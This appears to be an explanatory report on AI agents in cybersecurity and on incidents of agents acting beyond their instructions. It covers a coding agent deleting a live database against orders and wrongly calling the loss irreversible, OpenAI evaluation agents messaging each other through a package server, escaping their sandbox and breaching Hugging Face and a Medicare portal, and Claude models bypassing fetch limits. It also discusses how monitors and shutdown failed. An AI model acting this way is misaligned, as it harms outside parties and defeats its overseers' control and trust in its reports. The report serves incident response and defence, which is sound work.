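Defenders can give agents the same task and fix what the agents find. AISI spent two weeks using several advanced models to look for configuration errors in a test copy of its own research platform. The models helped find several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users, and staff fixed them.

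Large software makers are doing this on a much bigger scale. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes NCSC head Richard Horne as saying in November that major providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month.

Defenders have an advantage over attackers because they have the source code, can test without hiding, and can fix a flaw once for everyone who installs the update. But the update can also help attackers, who can use an agent to quickly compare the old and new versions and find the flaw.

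This leaves less time to install updates. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organizations to expose less to the internet and patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). That advice conflicts with waiting a few days before installing new packages, which protects against poisoned releases. A sensible compromise is to install fixes for known flaws in internet-facing systems immediately and delay routine package updates. Somebody still has to sort hundreds of updates into these two groups and check that the urgent ones don't break anything.

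### Which side gains more

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects attackers to gain more from AI for now because defenders can't yet use it as freely. Defenders have more to lose from a mistake, which supports this view. An attacker whose agent crashes a server can move on to another target, but a company whose defensive agent disconnects the wrong server may halt its own business.

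The evidence on actual attacks is less clear. In September and again in early November 2026, officials and reporters noted record patching but no matching rise in attacks. On November 24, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. These statements can all be true, because attackers may be using AI for intrusions they would otherwise have carried out by hand. Neither the NCSC nor CISA has published counts showing how many of the attacks would not have happened without AI.

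Real attackers also don't yet seem to need the capabilities the Astra models showed in the test. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new. Attackers can still exploit known flaws in organizations that haven't fixed them, and agents make it easy to try those flaws on many targets.

Defenders are therefore likely to benefit unevenly. A cloud provider that uses an agent to find a flaw can fix its own servers the same day. The date library's maintainer can find and fix a flaw almost as quickly, but each website that uses the library remains vulnerable until its owner installs the new version.

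## Harmful actions that nobody instructed

Suppose the date library's maintainer finds the website's user database empty one morning. The log contains one delete command, which the coding agent ran with the maintainer's credential. At least three causes could have left the same entry:

- The agent made a mistake. It was clearing a test database and used the address of the live one.
- The agent pursued its task past a restriction. Old records kept making a test fail, so it deleted them, although the instruction file prohibited changes to live data.
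- An outsider hijacked the agent with an instruction planted in an issue.

A credential that worked only for the test database would have prevented the loss in all three cases, but what else the maintainer should do depends on the cause. After a hijacking, the maintainer has to find the planted text and check what else the attacker took. If the agent ignored a written rule, the maintainer should have the harness enforce that rule and look for other rules it ignored.

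A delete command alone doesn't show why an agent ran it. Even the full session log can be ambiguous, because the reasoning text a model produces before acting doesn't always reflect what led to the action.

### Accidental data loss

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his project's live database, although he had told it to make no more changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then claimed that the deletion was irreversible, but Replit's rollback feature restored the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

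People usually cite this case as a mistake, and nothing in Lemkin's account suggests that deleting the data helped with the task. But the agent also ignored an explicit instruction, so the line between making a mistake and violating a restriction isn't always clear. The case also shows why teams should test recovery themselves rather than rely on the agent's description of the damage.

Newer models do better in tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a failure rate of 0.8% in a test of destructive actions, compared with 25.0% for Opus 4.5. In a harder test, which used Claude Code and had testers supply part of the agent's output, Mythos Preview still acted destructively in 18% to 25% of cases, and Opus 4.6 in 40% to 48%.

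### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were running a security evaluation, so the incident doesn't show how often agents doing ordinary programming work would behave this way.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 session transcripts and the agents' messages to one another. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report give the company's account.

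The evaluation, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known vulnerability. The agent has to exploit it to obtain a flag, a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox without internet access. They were supposed to work alone, but they could all install software through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. While looking for a way around their tasks, agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other in folder names on the package server. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents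 involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

On July 10, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. The next day, agents used the credentials and previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

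The two accounts differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI says the agents were mainly trying to cheat by looking up solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mostly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce valid flags without attacking the programs. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they got the flags, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about it. Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits the evidence better, because many agents kept going after they had the right answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the flags were obtained, so the break-in didn't improve the agents' scores.

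Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning text that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused. It continued after another agent posted "GO," which it treated as authorization. A few agents refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in.

### Which safeguards failed

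The sandbox blocked direct internet access, but the package server could connect to the internet to fetch software. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the server to send their own requests through it. OpenAI had also left out the safety classifiers, system prompts and automatic reviewer that its commercial agents use, partly to measure the models' full hacking ability. Its monitors for reasoning text weren't running on these evaluations either.

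OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident weren't aware of the board |
| June 27 | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
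| July 5 | Staff investigating a server crash found that agents had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the known flaw and resumed the evaluations on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual activity involving the package server's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

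Resuming on July 7 looks like the most damaging decision. Staff knew by then that agents had taken over the server, but they didn't understand how the agents were working together. The agents regained internet access within about a day.

Wijk and colleagues didn't assess these safeguards, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded them. The evidence about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI. The company has an interest in presenting the incident as fixable, but its account includes several embarrassing details.

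### The Medicare portal and other real websites

OpenAI took much longer to discover another break-in. On June 18, 2026, one of its research models got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model accessed both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model was not believed to have accessed personal information (*OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, SBS News, 2026).

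Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian and others, gives the timeline. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, about eight weeks after the break-in, while reviewing old records because of the Hugging Face incident. It notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, by emailing a public inbox on September 10, 84 days after the break-in. The agency's staff read the email the next day but didn't contact OpenAI for details until September 22.

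Anthropic has reported less serious cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior by Claude:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to get data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool.

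Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company rates the real-world impact as minimal but withholds the organizations' names and many details, partly at their request, so outsiders can't easily check that rating. According to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

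The link-shortening cases are the most relevant to ordinary coding agents. A harness may limit which addresses an agent can fetch, but the limit is weak if a permitted address can redirect the request elsewhere.

### What counts as an SI control incident

The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures." Those measures must serve to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it.

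The definition excludes hijacking as a primary cause, because the agencies treat actions caused by prompt injection or a planted backdoor as instructed. It clearly covers an agent that knowingly crosses a restriction. It can also cover a mistake, since the policy may be implicit. For example, a maintainer who asks an agent to fix a date bug may never have told it to leave the user database alone, but the request implies that restriction.

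The definition also covers incidents that affect nobody outside the organization. The unauthorized internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in May, more than a month before agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, would probably have counted as a control incident under this definition. An event that only creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident is a near-miss. For example, if a sandbox stops an agent from deleting live data, the team should still investigate why the agent tried.

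The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. The Hugging Face break-in was both, but an unauthorized payment by an agent could be a control incident without any hacking.

### The ten practices applied to Hugging Face

The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though some also suit companies that use these agents. The table applies the five stages to the Hugging Face incident.

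| Stage | Practices | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of the organization and its staff | Agents that were supposed to work alone shared a server that could reach the internet |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Testing and securing the monitors | Network tools raised alerts, but the reasoning monitors didn't cover these evaluations |
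| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analyzing evidence<br>6. Mitigation and shutdown | OpenAI kept enough records to reconstruct the attack, but staff let the evaluation continue in June |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before resuming | OpenAI resumed the evaluations before it understood how agents were communicating |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying the government<br>10. Sharing information publicly | OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21 |

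Under the first practice, the agencies recommend single-use infrastructure, communication only through intended channels and a strict list of permitted network addresses. Single-use package servers would have made it much harder for agents to find each other's messages. The agencies also advise operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit flaws. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but agents combined several unknown flaws in the package server to bypass the network restrictions.

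The recovery practice might have prevented the break-in if OpenAI had applied it strictly on July 5. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies also want senior executives involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. At OpenAI, on-call staff advised on June 27 that the evaluation could continue. An executive might have been more cautious, but only if given a clear account of what the agents had been doing since May.

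A small team can use the same stages. For the date library, preparation could mean writing down the agent's scope, limiting its credential and deciding who may revoke it. Recovery would mean finding the cause of an incident before restarting the agent, even if that delays a release.

### Who looks after the affected parties

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that NIST's guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. One of the guidance's ten practices concerns coordination with affected parties, and the agencies advise organizations to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. But this advice is for the organization that runs the agent. A victim also needs to know how to recognize such an attack, whom to call and what evidence to demand.

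The Australian case supports the criticism. A better notice from OpenAI would have helped, but so would a plan at Services Australia for handling such notices. Hugging Face was better prepared and announced the break-in three days before OpenAI's alert. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defense and to share details of the attack that others could study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

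NIST has started to look at the division of responsibilities more broadly. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces Internal Report 8621, which summarizes a May 14 workshop with more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The planned work includes updating NIST's general guide to incident response, improving the collection and sharing of information, and clarifying what model developers, deployers and users should each do. Participants couldn't draw on the summer's incidents, which became public after the workshop.

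### How well logs, alerts, shutdown and rollback worked

OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only because it had kept logs it could search months later. Analyzing logs is much harder than keeping them. The Hugging Face investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits. They had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and it made errors they didn't notice for some time. Agents may also try to alter logs or weaken monitoring, so a team should protect its logs from its own agents as well as from intruders.

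OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to detect this kind of behavior after studying the incident. The monitors would probably do worse on a future incident, which might look less familiar.

Rare events also make alerts hard to tune. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarizes results from Anthropic's monitoring, which found that Mythos Preview got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. At that upper limit, a million responses would contain 100 cases. A monitor that caught all 100 but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other responses would raise about ten false alarms for each real case.

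An alert also has to lead to action. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This would have been fast enough to interrupt the 13-hour expansion through Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster approach, in which a classifier blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. However, a false alarm then ends legitimate work.

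Most of these monitors are AI models. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI to monitor and restrain their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. According to Johnson, the October practices include a caution against depending on AI alone.

OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs soon after it began investigating the July 19 alert. Responders then disabled 311 package repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. But they didn't report until July 23 that all work with the research model's family had been shut down, and they found another version still running on July 29.

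Stopping an agent doesn't remove what it has left behind. Earlier agents had stored material on the package server for forging administrator credentials, and on July 19, agents running on a different model found it and used it to regain control. A team that shuts down a coding agent should therefore revoke its credentials and look for new accounts, scheduled tasks and changed startup files.

Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends that teams prepare for this by listing each system's accounts and keys, tracing where its data goes, and deciding which parts they can isolate without stopping essential services. For the date library, the list would fit on one page, and the maintainer could test it by revoking the agent's token on a quiet day.

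**Rollback.** Replit's customer got the data back, but rollback works only on systems the operator controls. It can't withdraw a form that an agent has submitted to someone else's website or take back private data that strangers have copied. Restoring a system can also restore the weakness that let the agent in. OpenAI rebuilt the package server in July, which erased the old message board, but agents created a new one two days later. A coding team should keep backups that the agent's credential can't delete, and practice restoring them.

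These incidents are better evidence of what goes wrong when monitoring and response are weak than of how often good monitoring succeeds. Developers have an incentive to publicize the incidents they investigated, and nobody can count the ones their monitors missed. Johnson reports that many researchers at leading AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer.

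### Access control or a new source of threat

One view is that these incidents are ordinary failures of access control. Anthropic's disclosure in July that its models had gained access to real systems during security evaluations gives this view some support. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. On this view, the connection was to blame, because the models had been instructed to attack a target and could reach real ones.

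The Hugging Face incident also involved familiar weaknesses, including exposed passwords and a shared server with a route to the internet. OpenAI writes that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication remain as important as ever.

The other view is that an agent's own choices are a new source of threat. To test this, Anthropic edited one of its transcripts to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation. It reports that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm, so the false belief about the environment can't fully explain what the model did. In the OpenAI incident, agents found new flaws, divided the work and continued after writing that the attack was unauthorized. One of the investigators, writing for the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

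Training can make such behavior more or less likely. OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems outside the task increased during one of its research model's training runs, and that some of these attempts had earned rewards. Claude Mythos Preview also failed much less often than Opus 4.5 in the same test, which suggests that the behavior depends on the model as well as its permissions.

The access control view is still the better guide to a coding team's first steps. A narrow credential limits the damage whether the agent makes a mistake, violates a restriction or is hijacked, and the team can set it up without understanding the model. But the controls have to withstand an agent that may search for gaps for days, which few companies expect of an employee. They also can't prevent harm through access that the agent needs for its work. An agent that maintains a live database has to be able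 to change it, so the team depends partly on the model's behavior and on backups.

It is unclear how much of this applies to ordinary programming. Anthropic thinks Claude is unlikely to behave as it did in the security evaluations when nobody has told it to carry out an attack. OpenAI found in early experiments that its commercial harness and system prompt reduced agents' tendency to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. But some of Anthropic's October cases came from internal use rather than evaluations, and a model can submit the wrong form or get around a download limit without being told to attack anything.

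A coding team can directly reduce the risk from impossible tasks. A bug-fixing agent may face such a task when a test requires a service the agent can't reach or a password it doesn't have. OpenAI is now training its models to report broken tasks, ask for clarification or stop. The date library's maintainer can ask for similar behavior in the project's instruction file, and should treat an agent's report that it couldn't finish as an acceptable result.
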